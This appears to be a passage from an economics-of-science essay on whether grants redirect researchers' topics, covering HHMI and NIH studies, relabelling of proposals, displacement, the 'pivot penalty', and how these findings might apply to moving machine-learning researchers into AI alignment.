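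Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still depended largely on the NIH. They estimate that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less, adjusting for the papers' age, than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

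The HHMI scientists' topics also changed somewhat more than the prizewinners' did. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each scientist's papers from 1986–1994 with those from 1998–2006. About 8.5% of the HHMI scientists' later keywords had appeared on their earlier papers, compared with 10.4% for the prizewinners. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the overlap was about 10% lower for the HHMI scientists. Part of this gap may come from the number of papers, since someone who publishes more will use more keywords, and her old ones may make up a smaller share. Most of the later keywords were new in both groups, so NIH funding had hardly kept anyone fixed to one set of topics.

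HHMI doesn't appoint scientists at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no list of those who narrowly missed out. They used each scientist's publications, NIH funding, type of laboratory, gender and other characteristics to estimate p, the probability of being appointed. In one version of the analysis, they then gave each prizewinner a weight of

p / (1 − p)

Azoulay and colleagues weighted the prizewinners by their odds of appointment, so that as a group they resemble the scientists HHMI chose. A prizewinner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 20% chance as a quarter of a person. They left out four HHMI scientists whose records were too good for any prizewinner to match, and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of being chosen. For the publication estimates, they also compared each group's output before and after the appointments, which removes any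 fixed differences in talent.

The weights can't account for information the selection panel had that isn't in the records. HHMI's panel reads candidates' plans, and it may favour people who are already about to try something new. Universities nominate the candidates, so scientists can't put themselves forward, but the panel still chooses among them. The two groups' output diverged only four or five years after the appointments. If the panel had picked people who were about to succeed, the output would probably have diverged sooner. But the panel could still have picked more adventurous people, which would explain both the additional successes and the additional failures.

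Even if the appointments caused the difference, it is unclear which part of them did so. HHMI scientists received more money as well as more time, freedom and expert advice, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. They were also an elite group, and many were tenured or close to it, so longer grants might do less for an ordinary researcher with an insecure job.

Freedom also doesn't help a funder steer scientists toward a particular topic. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former HHMI scientists how they had used their freedom. Some had wanted to start at once on a new disease, a different laboratory organism or another discipline, and others had waited until their first renewal. HHMI had no particular topic in mind, so any of these changes could suit it. A funder who wants more work on one topic would have to choose people who already want to study it, and accept that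 some of them will use their freedom to switch to other topics.

### How reviewers treat a change of topic

The prospect of renewal can discourage scientists from changing topic even when their current grant allows it. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 periods of NIH funding that began between 1980 and 2015. They measured change of topic by how many of the keyword pairs on the resulting papers were absent from the investigator's papers of the previous five years. The tenth of grants with the largest change had a renewal rate of roughly 39%, compared with 45% for the tenth with the smallest, a difference of 6.9 percentage points before rounding.

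Grants on topics that were new to science as a whole were renewed more often. NIH reviewers therefore seem more comfortable with a new subject than with an investigator who is new to the subject. This is discouraging for a funder that hopes its recruits will later win NIH grants.

Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only which grants were renewed, and some of the scientists who changed topic may have chosen to apply for a new grant instead of a renewal. The reviewers may also have been right to prefer investigators who knew the field. But grants that were riskier by several measures were penalised most when the investigator was inexperienced or the research area was new. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that reviewers should be more tolerant of risk in these cases, because that is when they know least about what might succeed.

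Franzoni and Veugelers (2026) review similar evidence from several countries in *The Economics of Science*. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5–2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. This is a modest disadvantage, given an average success rate of 21.4%. It suggests that panel members' need to agree works against novel proposals.

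Rejection can also make researchers more cautious. Early-career researchers who won grants from the European Research Council, a major EU funder, later published more novel work than those who were turned down. But part of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants cut back on novel research, perhaps to prepare a safer application. Comparing the two groups can therefore overstate how much a grant encourages new ideas.

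Some funders now give each panel member a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal that the others dislike, or draw lots among proposals that are good enough. Franzoni and Veugelers report that golden tickets and, in some cases, lotteries do well in simulations, but there is little evidence yet from real competitions. Letting staff decide, as ARPA-E does, won't necessarily get more risky projects funded. From 1990 to 2006 the NSF let its programme directors fund risky projects without outside review, but they used only a small part of the money available.

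### What a retraining grant would have to cover

In 2019, Myers knew of no grant that existed solely to help scientists change topic. The Alzheimer's Association's grant for newcomers comes close, but it pays for pilot research more than for learning.

A full retraining grant would have to replace most of what the scientist gives up by moving. The table gives a hypothetical two-year budget for a biologist who earns $157,000 a year, the average salary in Myers and Tham's survey. The other amounts are invented.

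| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Half of her salary, so that she has time to learn | $157,000 |
| A postdoc who already knows the new subject | $180,000 |
| Equipment and pilot experiments | $100,000 |
| One member of her old team, to finish existing projects | $80,000 |
| Courses and visits to other laboratories | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$532,000** |

This is about an eighth of the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30% change of topic. The comparison makes retraining look cheaper than it is, because a $4 million research grant would also pay for years of work on the new topic. After two years of retraining, the biologist would still have to win a research grant, probably from reviewers who prefer specialists. The funder could reserve money for those who finish, but the total cost would then be much higher.

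Two years may also be too short, given that HHMI scientists took four or five to pull ahead of their peers. An untenured scientist would also need her university's protection, since she would publish less while learning. The university could postpone her tenure decision at no cost to the funder.

We don't know how many scientists would want such a grant. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors planned to spend only about 8% of their imaginary grants on their own training, the smallest share of any category. But the question wasn't about changing topic, and a professor who wanted to change might prefer to hire someone with the right skills rather than learn them herself. Others might take the grant, spend two years learning, and then return to their old subject. The funder could reduce that risk by paying for the second year only after seeing a serious research plan on the new topic.

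A retraining programme would be fairly easy to test. If more qualified scientists applied than the funder could support, it could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would then be equally keen to change topics, on average, which the HHMI comparison couldn't ensure. The funder would have to follow both groups for several years after the grants ended to see whether the winners stayed with the new topic and whether the losers changed topics without help.

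## Whether the work changes or only its description

Suppose a foundation offers grants for research on heatwaves and gives one to a plant scientist who studies a soybean disease. She might run the experiments she had already planned and describe them as a study of crops in hot weather. She might run a heat experiment that another funder would have paid for. Or she might run a heat experiment that nobody would have done without the foundation. Her reports to the foundation could look much the same in all three cases, but only in the third has the grant added to research on heatwaves.

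### Proposals that changed more than papers

The European Union redesigns its research programme every seven years, and since 2008 it has called for health research closer to patients and health services. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (first posted in 2023 and later revised) examines whether projects and papers both moved in that direction. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues compared 2008–2014 with 2015–2021. They included several NIH programmes for collaborative research, as well as life science grants from the European Research Council, whose applicants choose their own topics.

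They sorted 26,510 projects into five kinds of research: basic biomedical, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in the population, and health management and policy. After classifying 100 projects by hand, they had software learn which words were typical of each kind. The method, called naive Bayes, gives each kind a score:

score = share of projects of that kind × P(word 1) × P(word 2) × …

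where each P is the probability of seeing that word in a project of that kind. The software assigns the project to the kind with the highest score. It agreed with the experts on 82% of a random sample. A version trained on 200 papers sorted the resulting publications, with an accuracy of about 95%.

In the first period, the EU's health projects were spread fairly evenly across the five kinds, apart from a small share on risk factors. In the second, fewer than 5% were basic biomedical research and more than a third were on management and policy. The papers changed in the same way, but less, and a substantial share were still basic research. More than 80% of the European Research Council's projects were basic research in both periods, so the change in the EU's health projects isn't just a new fashion in how European scientists write proposals.

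Relabelling could explain why the projects changed more than the papers. Suppose "protein" is eight times as common in basic projects as in policy projects, while "guideline" is ten times as common in policy projects. If there are equally many projects of each kind, a summary that uses each word once will be classified as policy research, at odds of ten to eight. An applicant could therefore move a project from basic to policy research by adding a sentence about clinical guidelines, without changing the experiments.

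But the gap could also appear without any relabelling. If basic projects make up 5% of the total and each produces four times as many papers as each of the others, they will account for about 17% of the papers. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also point out that proposals and papers are different kinds of document. Researchers use a proposal to explain why the work will be useful and a paper to report what they did, so the same project may sound more practical in the proposal.

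The comparison is therefore a good reason not to judge a programme by its proposals alone, but it doesn't show how much of the change was only in the wording. The papers did change, which suggests the EU got at least some of the research it asked for. It may have done so by choosing different scientists, since the study followed programmes and not individual careers.

### When a word becomes a liability

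Researchers also change their wording to avoid losing money. In early 2025, US agencies began screening grants for terms related to diversity, gender and climate. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) reports a finding by the news organisation Grist that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in their title or summary fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. Part of the fall occurred because the NSF approved fewer climate grants, but the phrase "extreme weather" became more common.

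Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, said he now writes "weather extremes" in proposals, and that grants that are obviously about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase. In late 2024, his team promised the NSF that it would consult a diverse group of farmers. After the change of government, the agency asked the team to remove that line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". The team did so, and the NSF approved the grant. The planned research on farming in the Midwest seems to have stayed the same.

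A label that once attracted money can also lead to a project's cancellation. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had been called climate research only to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration eliminated it because of that label. In a count of climate projects, it would have appeared as an increase under Biden and a decrease under Trump, though by the scientist's account it had little to do with climate.

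These examples show that relabelling happens but not how common it is. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked for a broader pattern among economists, who usually post working papers before a journal reviews them. They collected 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and searched the abstracts for 197 terms on a published list of words that agencies had flagged. Many of these terms have unrelated technical uses in economics, such as "equity" for shares in a company and "race" for a contest, so they used a language model to pick out terms that referred to gender, race or the environment.

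They then compared US universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less, before and after the screening began. The share of papers using flagged terms in these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the policy had no effect. Only about 11% of papers used the terms in this way, so the fall is substantial if it is real. The share at the more dependent universities also fell by about 3 points relative to British papers, though that estimate is less certain.

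The size of the effect depends on how Rohner and colleagues measure it. When they followed individual economists and classified them by their own university, the fall was only 1.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the first version of the study, they reported a fall of 7.5 points, using about half as many papers and measuring each university's dependence on the NSF alone. That version had only 1,623 papers in its more dependent group, compared with 7,621 in the latest one, so the smaller estimate is probably more reliable.

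Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the result better than direct loss of grants. Economists may have wanted to protect their university or their own chances of a future grant, even though no agency had to approve their working papers. Lost grants don't seem to be the cause, since fewer than a fifth of the US papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the estimates were similar without those papers.

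### Whether economists changed their topics

An economist could respond to the list by deleting a word, dropping a side result about women, or giving up a study of the gender pay gap. To distinguish these responses, Rohner and colleagues used the language model to classify whether gender, race or the environment was central to each paper that used a flagged term in one of those contexts. Papers for which it was central made up 62% of this group and accounted for about half of the fall. If economists had only deleted passing mentions, the number of papers with a central focus on these topics should not have fallen.

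However, the model assessed this only for papers that contained a flagged term. The list includes "women" but not "mothers", so an economist who rewrote a study of women's pay as a study of mothers' pay could have dropped out of the count without changing her topic. The list covers environmental research especially poorly. Before 2025, 85% of papers on gender or race used a flagged word in that context, but only 25% of papers on the environment did.

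Among the papers that used flagged words most heavily, the full texts changed in the same direction as the abstracts, though most of these estimates were imprecise. This is some evidence that economists didn't edit only their abstracts. An abstract of the study that circulated in July 2026 described the changes as "not simply semantic", but Rohner and colleagues left that claim out of their latest abstract, which seems wise. Some economists probably changed topics, but a measure built from the flagged words can't show how many.

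Marginal Revolution's *A natural experiment in economics* (2026), a blog post about the July version, suggests that the change may be partly due to economists losing a reason to pander. If some of them had added references to gender or climate because funders and colleagues liked them, then the earlier papers were the relabelled ones, and these economists are now describing the same work more plainly. The study can't rule this out because it measures how economists' wording changed, not what they would have written without pressure.

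### The same work with a different sponsor

Economists call it displacement when a grant pays for work that would have happened anyway. A scientist can describe such work honestly, so comparing proposals with papers won't reveal displacement. To find it, researchers have to know what happens to scientists who don't get the money.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applications for the NIH's standard grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A simple comparison gave similar results to one that isolates differences in funding unrelated to the applicant's quality.

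The explanation Jacob and Lefgren propose is that scientists compete in a market with several funders, so those who lose at the NIH get money elsewhere. If q is the share of losing applicants who find equivalent funding, then

extra papers per grant = (1 − q) × (papers with funding − papers without funding)

Suppose a scientist would publish 15 papers with funding and 10 without it. If 80% of rejected applicants find other money, rejected applicants as a group will average 14 papers, one fewer than the winners. These values are invented, but the one-paper difference matches the size of the effect that Jacob and Lefgren found. If only 10% of rejected applicants found other money, each grant would produce 4.5 extra papers.

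The result doesn't mean that the public paid $1.7 million for one paper. When a scientist who loses at the NIH wins a foundation grant, somebody else misses out on that grant. A larger NIH budget would leave more foundation money for other people, and the comparison between winners and losers doesn't count what they would do with it. Winners may also have used the money to write better papers instead of more of them. Scientists also often hold several grants at once, as *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* points out, so it is hard to say which one paid for a particular paper.

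Jacob and Lefgren counted papers and not topics, so their results can't tell a funder whether grants steer research. If every winner published 15 papers on a new subject, while the losers found other money and published 14 on their old one, the grants would seem to have had almost no effect, even though they had completely changed what the winners studied. In Myers's data, NIH winners did move closer to the funded topic than losers, but the difference faded after four to five years.

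Displacement should be less common in a new field with few funders. A scientist whose proposal fails there can't easily send the same plan somewhere else, so the work is less likely to happen without the grant. If she still has money for her old topic, a grant for the new one moves some of her time from the old field to the new one, which is what a funder trying to redirect research wants.

The advantage is weaker if researchers can study the new topic very cheaply or with flexible money they already have. It also shrinks as the field becomes popular. Once other funders arrive, q rises, and a foundation that keeps making the same grants will increasingly pay for work that someone else would have supported. The foundation might then do better to fund projects the newcomers have rejected.

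### AI research under the name of safety

In AI, relabelling is a particular worry because "safety" can describe almost any improvement in how a model behaves. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared language models' scores on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, with their general ability. More capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks, so a company could build a larger model it had already planned and present the higher score as progress in safety. Such a model might really be safer in some ways, but a grant to produce it would mostly pay for work that companies already have good reasons to do. The problem doesn't affect all safety research equally, because more capable models looked more dangerous on some other tests, such as those of knowledge useful for making weapons. The models studied are now several generations old, and the pattern may have changed. Some funders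 have also become more specific. For example, a general gain in ability wouldn't be enough to answer Thinking Machines Lab's question about defensive and offensive cyber skills.

### How to tell the three cases apart

A funder would need evidence from the research itself, from applicants who lost, and from other funders' records.

| Evidence | New wording | Same work, different sponsor | New work |
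|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and summaries | Change | May not change | Usually change |
| Methods, materials and data | Stay the same | Follow existing plans | Depart from existing plans |
| Similar applicants who lost | Carry on with the same work under the old name | Do the proposed work with other money | Mostly don't do the proposed work |

The simplest way to check whether only the wording changed is to have specialists read the methods sections of a researcher's papers from before and after a grant, without knowing which are which and with the funder's preferred terms removed. They could also compare the data she used, the equipment she bought and the people she hired, all of which are harder to relabel than an abstract. Even a careful study of published papers can fail to distinguish new work from new wording. For example, the comparison of energy scientists before and after ARPA-E grants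 relied on the text of their papers, so part of the shift it found could be a change in vocabulary.

To identify displacement, researchers need to compare grant winners with people who wanted the same grant but didn't get it. Suppose a funder chooses by lottery among good proposals for a new topic. Before the lottery, 25% of the applicants' papers were on the topic. Five years later, 60% of the winners' papers mention it, but specialists who read the methods judge that only 40% are really about it, compared with 30% of the losers' papers.

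The winners' papers seem to have moved 35 percentage points towards the topic. Of these, 20 points reflect only changes in wording, and 5 would have come without the grant, since the losers moved that far too. The grant caused the remaining 10. If other funders paid for the losers' work on the topic, the grants probably saved those funders some money, and their records might show what they spent it on instead.

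The funder could also ask applicants, before the lottery, to list everywhere else they had sent the same plan and to say what they would do if all their applications failed. Applicants have a reason to claim that the work won't happen without the grant. But the funder could later check how often such claims were true among those who lost the lottery, and use the results to judge the next set of applications.

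## Whether researchers do good work after changing topic

Researchers who change topic in response to funding can produce disappointing work, but two studies seem to disagree about how likely this is. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues found that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work. But Myers found that the NIH's targeted grants were at least as productive as its open ones.

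### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues gave each paper a pivot score from 0 to 1, using the citation measure of topic distance described in the first section. Suppose an economist's earlier papers cited economics and general science journals in the ratio 4 to 3. If her next paper cites no economics journals, but cites general science and virology journals in the ratio 3 to 4, its pivot score is 0.64. If the new paper's ratio is instead 7 to 24, the score is 0.83.

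They applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and a similar one to 1.7 million patents. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

The gap was much smaller when Hill and colleagues compared each author's papers far from their earlier work with the same author's papers closer to it. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from differences between researchers who make large pivots and those who don't.

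| | Close papers | Distant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who rarely move | 90 papers, 8% hits | 10 papers, 6% hits |
| Authors who often move | 10 papers, 3% hits | 90 papers, 1% hits |
| **All authors** | **7.5% hits** | **1.5% hits** |

The raw gap is 6 percentage points, but an individual author loses only 2 points by changing topic. The 2-point loss is the relevant figure for a funder deciding whether to redirect a particular scientist.

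Even that comparison doesn't account for why an author changed topic when she did. A scientist may try a new subject because her old one has stopped producing results, or she may write a paper far from her usual work as a side project and give it little time. In both cases, the paper might do badly for reasons other than its distance from her earlier work.

### When events push researchers to move

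Hill and colleagues studied unplanned changes of topic during the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew researchers from many fields to one urgent subject. The median pivot, a measure of how far a paper is from a researcher's earlier work, was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for other papers. COVID-19 papers attracted unusually many citations, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work did worse than those by researchers who had moved less.

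The pandemic led many researchers to change topic at once, but it doesn't explain why some moved further from their earlier work than others. The virologists who moved least also knew the most about coronaviruses, and everyone worked in a hurry. Researchers with three years to learn a subject might do better than those who wrote about COVID-19 within months.

The other test used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because of error or fraud. Scientists who have built on that paper may have to look for a new subject through no fault of their own. Hill and colleagues found that these scientists moved further from their earlier topics than comparable researchers did, and that the impact of their work fell. This addresses the concern that people change topic when they are running out of ideas. But a retraction can also damage the reputation of everyone who relied on the paper, and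 they may have lost months of work, so some of the fall might have happened even if they had not changed topic.

Political pressure has produced similar results. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) covers US scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China. As relations between the countries worsened, these scientists had trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. The citation impact of their work fell and stayed lower, and those who pivoted had less impact. Here too, the change of topic coincided with other losses. A scientist with less money, and perhaps fewer collaborators, would probably have written less influential papers on her old subject as well.

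None of the three cases isolates the penalty for changing topic, but they make it unlikely that the penalty arises only because weaker researchers move more often. The cases also differ from a grant programme, in which researchers choose to move and bring money with them.

### Poorer work or a poorer reception

A paper by a researcher who is new to a topic might get few citations because it is worse than others on the subject, or because the people who would find it useful have never heard of the author. The funder needs to pay for training if the work is worse, but introductions and conference invitations may be enough if it is as good but overlooked.

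Reputation can't fully explain the penalty for changing topic. Hill and colleagues found the penalty at every career stage, including among researchers who had little reputation to lose. Patents that departed further from an inventor's earlier work also had less market impact, and investors have no particular reason to care whether an inventor is well known among academics.

The evidence for a lack of expertise is somewhat stronger. Papers with larger pivots made less use of the combinations of earlier work that researchers in a field normally build on, as you would expect if their authors didn't yet know the literature. A lack of expertise would also help explain why the penalty has grown. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Working with others doesn't seem to remove the penalty, which held across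 different kinds of collaboration.

High-pivot preprints, which researchers post online before a journal has accepted them, were less likely to be published later, so the disadvantage appears before most readers have had a chance to cite the work. Referees could be rejecting weak papers or distrusting unfamiliar names. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a study of journal peer review, gives some reason to doubt that referees are generally hostile to work that crosses disciplines. It found only modest associations, both positive and negative, between interdisciplinarity and referees' judgements, and self-described interdisciplinary journals gave such work higher ratings. But a pivoting author can write a paper within one discipline, so the study doesn't directly test how referees treat researchers who change topic.

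Applicants to doctoral programmes are a useful case because they have little reputation in either their old field or their new one. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to be admitted. There is only suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Students who enrolled after changing discipline were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to publish exceptionally often or write exceptionally influential papers.

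If admissions committees had demanded higher scores from applicants changing discipline out of prejudice, those they admitted should have done better than their classmates. Their graduation results were worse, so the committees may have been right to worry about them. But these students could also have done worse because their departments gave them no help with the background they lacked.

In an editorial responding to the pivot penalty study, *Nature* argued that the problem must be addressed and that willingness to explore new fields should be encouraged and celebrated, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. That would help researchers whose good work is overlooked. If researchers who change fields struggle mainly because they don't know enough yet, celebrating the move will not do much for their work, but paying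 for six months of study might.

### The evaluator's objections

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, had one evaluator assess a preprint of the study. The evaluator praised the study's strong data and broad applicability but had four concerns (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

The first was that the study did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. A chemist who spends a year on an unsuccessful biology project may bring back a technique that improves her chemistry for a decade. The study would count her later papers as small pivots and credit none of the improvement to the biology paper.

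The second was the timing of rewards. If readers take longer to notice work by newcomers, early citation counts will overstate the eventual penalty. A researcher's pivot score also falls, by construction, once she has published a few papers on the new topic. The penalty therefore best describes her first papers, and a funder who supports her for ten years may care more about the later ones.

The evaluator also suggested that journals' preferences may have changed. If editors increasingly favour specialised work, the penalty for pivoting could grow even if the quality of pivoting authors' papers has not fallen. This is a plausible alternative to the burden of knowledge as an explanation for the trend, but it would not explain why distant patents do worse in the market.

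The last objection was to measuring distance by journals rather than fields. A scientist who switches from citing one journal to citing another on nearly the same subject will seem to have moved. Someone who goes from physics to medicine but keeps citing *Nature* and *Science* will seem to have moved less than she did. Such random errors would usually make the penalty look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created it.

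### Grants that did at least as well

Myers compared what targeted and open grants produced. He relied on the NIH budget differences described earlier, which mean that equally good proposals can win at one institute and lose at another with less money. He made the comparison separately for about 29,500 open applications and 4,900 RFA applications. The RFA proposals are less closely matched because each call has its own one-off panel, so he had to assign each call to one of the NIH's broader groups of panels to find comparable proposals.

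Myers measured the average impact factor of the journals in which scientists published, which reflects how often other researchers cite a typical recent paper in each journal. Winning an open grant raised it by about 8% and winning an RFA raised it by about 16%, though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Once Myers accounted for the applicants' characteristics, the figures were about 8% and 9%. In his most detailed comparison, both were about 7%. Any advantage of RFA grants therefore seems to have come from the people who applied for them.

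Before applying, the RFA applicants had published about as many papers as the open applicants, in journals with slightly lower impact factors. Their proposals also received slightly worse scores, although different panels scored the two groups. Afterwards, the RFA applicants published an average of 10.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 9.0 for the open applicants. The difference may be because they had strengths that their earlier publication counts did not reflect, or because the NIH chose subjects on which it had become easier to publish.

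Myers became more favourable to targeted grants as he revised the study. ACSH, summarising an early version, reports that RFAs increased publications by 16–24% and quotes Myers as saying they "create more not better science". By the published version, Myers thought the productivity of the scientists who pursued targeted grants might more than offset the extra cost of redirecting them. The evidence that targeted grants were no worse is fairly good, but the evidence that they were better is weaker because the result depends heavily on which characteristics he takes into account.

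### How both findings can be true

Hill and colleagues measured what happens to a paper as its author moves further from their earlier work, while Myers measured what a funder gets for a grant, which also depends on who applies. A call for proposals can attract strong researchers even if each of them does weaker work than they would have on their usual topic.

Suppose a strong scientist would write 12 useful papers with an open grant, but only 10 with a targeted grant because she has to learn a new subject. A typical winner of an open grant writes 9. The funder compares her 10 papers with the typical 9 and concludes that targeted grants are more productive, even though changing topic reduced her output by 2 papers.

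Whether science gains when a researcher changes topic for a targeted grant depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have won an open grant, she would have written 12 papers on her old topic instead of 10 on the funder's. Someone else now gets that open grant and writes 9 papers, so the two grants produce 19 papers, compared with 21 if both had been open. The targeted grant would still be worthwhile if a paper on the funder's topic were worth at least 1.2 times as much as one on her old topic. If she would otherwise have had no grant and done little research, the funder would gain even if papers on the two topics were worth the same. Myers's comparison of grants doesn't show which case is more common.

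The two studies also cover moves of different distances. Most RFA applicants already worked close to the subject of the call, which is partly why Myers estimated that it would take so much money to move them further. Other differences between scientists could easily hide a small penalty for a small move. The COVID-19 papers show that the penalty can be larger when people move much further, so a funder who hopes to recruit from distant fields can take little reassurance from Myers's result.

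The penalty is also an average. The outsiders who entered subfields after a leading scientist died wrote unusually many highly cited papers, but they probably chose subjects where their existing skills were useful. A funder could look for this match too, for example by asking applicants which of their current methods they could use in the new topic.

### Citations in a neglected field

Both studies judge work partly by citations to the paper or its journal, but citations mainly measure attention. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, warn that scientific output is hard to observe, and quote an earlier description of the scientific paper as an "elastic yardstick" of achievement.

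Citation counts are an especially poor guide to quality in a field that few people study. Suppose a paper needs 100 citations within five years to reach the top 5% of a broad discipline. If only 15 papers a year are published on a neglected topic within it, a paper cited by all of them for five years would have 75 citations. It would need another 25 from researchers on other topics, who have less use for it. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic would be fairer, but the top 5% of 15 papers is less than one paper a year.

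Work in a neglected field may also take a long time to attract readers, as the early research on mRNA vaccines did. A funder that judged its recruits by their citations after three years might drop them just before other researchers began to follow their work. It might also encourage them to choose questions close to popular subjects, where more people would cite the answers, and so lose much of the research on the neglected field that it had paid for.

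However, people can also use a lack of readers to excuse poor work. Newcomers to a small field may repeat old mistakes, and they may have no colleagues who know enough to correct them. A funder can't assume that a paper is good just because its subject is neglected.

Some fields allow more direct measures of quality. A researcher could use the scores that Hill and Stein used for protein structures to test whether scientists new to a family of proteins produce worse structures than those who have studied it for years. In other fields, a funder could pay specialists to judge whether a paper's methods are sound without seeing the authors' names, or pay another team to repeat the main results. If the newcomers' work proved sound but was rarely cited, the problem would be a lack of attention from other researchers. If it proved unsound, the funder could check whether the same researchers' third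 or fourth papers were better before deciding that they should have kept their old topic.

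## Whether findings from biomedicine hold for machine learning

A virologist who changes topic may need new animals, new safety approvals and several years before she can publish anything, whereas a machine learning researcher may only need to download a different dataset. On its own, this difference would mean that Myers's NIH estimates greatly overstate the cost of moving machine learning researchers into alignment. But machine learning researchers also have better-paid alternatives than virologists do, and many of them don't depend on grants.

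### How the two fields differ

Myers divides the costs of changing direction into tangible ones, such as equipment, and intangible ones, such as a scientist's preferences and ways of thinking. The tangible costs should be lower in machine learning, because the same GPU can train a translation model one month and test another model for deception the next, while a colony of laboratory monkeys suits only some questions. Researchers also share code and open-weight models, so a newcomer can often build on someone else's work within days. The saving is smaller for projects that need a large training run, which most academics can't afford on any topic.

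Apart from the need for equipment, changing topic may be no easier in machine learning than in biomedicine. A researcher still has to learn which questions are open and which methods have failed, and persuade a new group of people to take her seriously. Myers estimated the combined effect of these difficulties and the cost of equipment, so we can't separate the two in his figure.

Machine learning projects are also shorter. Many go from idea to paper in months, while a biomedical project can take years, so a researcher risks less time by trying a new topic. If a failed attempt means losing everything she would otherwise have produced, she loses a sixth as much in a six-month attempt as in a three-year one. But she can go back to her old topic just as quickly, so a funder may find it easier to attract people than to keep them. The pace of the field might also make her reluctant to leave her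 topic, since she would have a lot to catch up on after a year away. On balance, short projects probably make it easier for researchers to change topics.

Grant funders probably have less influence over AI researchers than over biomedical researchers, because fewer AI researchers depend on grants. The head of a biomedical laboratory has to keep winning grants to keep it open, whereas most AI researchers work in industry and have no laboratory to fund. A manager could easily move a company researcher to alignment, but an outside funder would usually have to offer her a new position, since she may not be able to accept a grant in her current job. University researchers still need money for students and computing, so the NIH findings should apply better to them.

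High industry pay makes it expensive to recruit researchers from companies or keep professors who have industry offers, but it doesn't necessarily make alignment more expensive than other academic topics. A professor who has turned down industry gives up the same salary whether she studies alignment or computer vision. Industry pay affects her choice between them only if one would give her a better chance of a company job later. Companies hire alignment researchers too, so this could draw her toward alignment or away from it.

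How far researchers would have to move from their current work varies most of all. Someone who fine-tunes language models to follow instructions could study whether fine-tuning makes them deceptive, using much the same code. That move might be no larger than the one between Myers's two monkey vaccine trials, though nobody seems to have measured it on his scale. A researcher who works on image compression would have more to learn, and one who took up the theory of what it means for a system to have aims might have to start almost from scratch. The short distance makes it easier for people who already work on language models to change topics. It also makes it easier for them to relabel existing work, because a small change in the work is hard to tell from a change in its description.

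### The rush into language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months researchers across computer science were writing about large language models. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 papers on the subject posted to the preprint site arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. By mid-2023, language models featured in 12% of all arXiv papers in computer science and statistics. In arXiv's computers and society category, the share rose from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% that year.

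In 2023, 49.5% of the first authors had no earlier paper on the site in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, up from 41% in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually more senior, the share rose from 29% to 39%, so established researchers were moving into the field as well as students.

However, only 57% of the new first authors had an earlier paper in another field. By that count, roughly 28% of all first authors in 2023 had moved from another field, and about 21% had no earlier paper on the site. Some of that 21% were presumably students, and others may have published only in journals.

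Most researchers who took up language models seem to have stayed close to their earlier work. Movva and colleagues found that the new authors tended to use the models in their home fields, such as computer vision, software engineering and security. Authors with a background in NLP wrote more about how to improve, understand and evaluate the models. A security researcher who tries to trick a chatbot into revealing private data, for example, can use much of what she already knows on a new target.

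Papers also leave out some of the research done inside companies. The combined share of language model papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023. The companies were probably publishing less of their work rather than losing interest in the subject.

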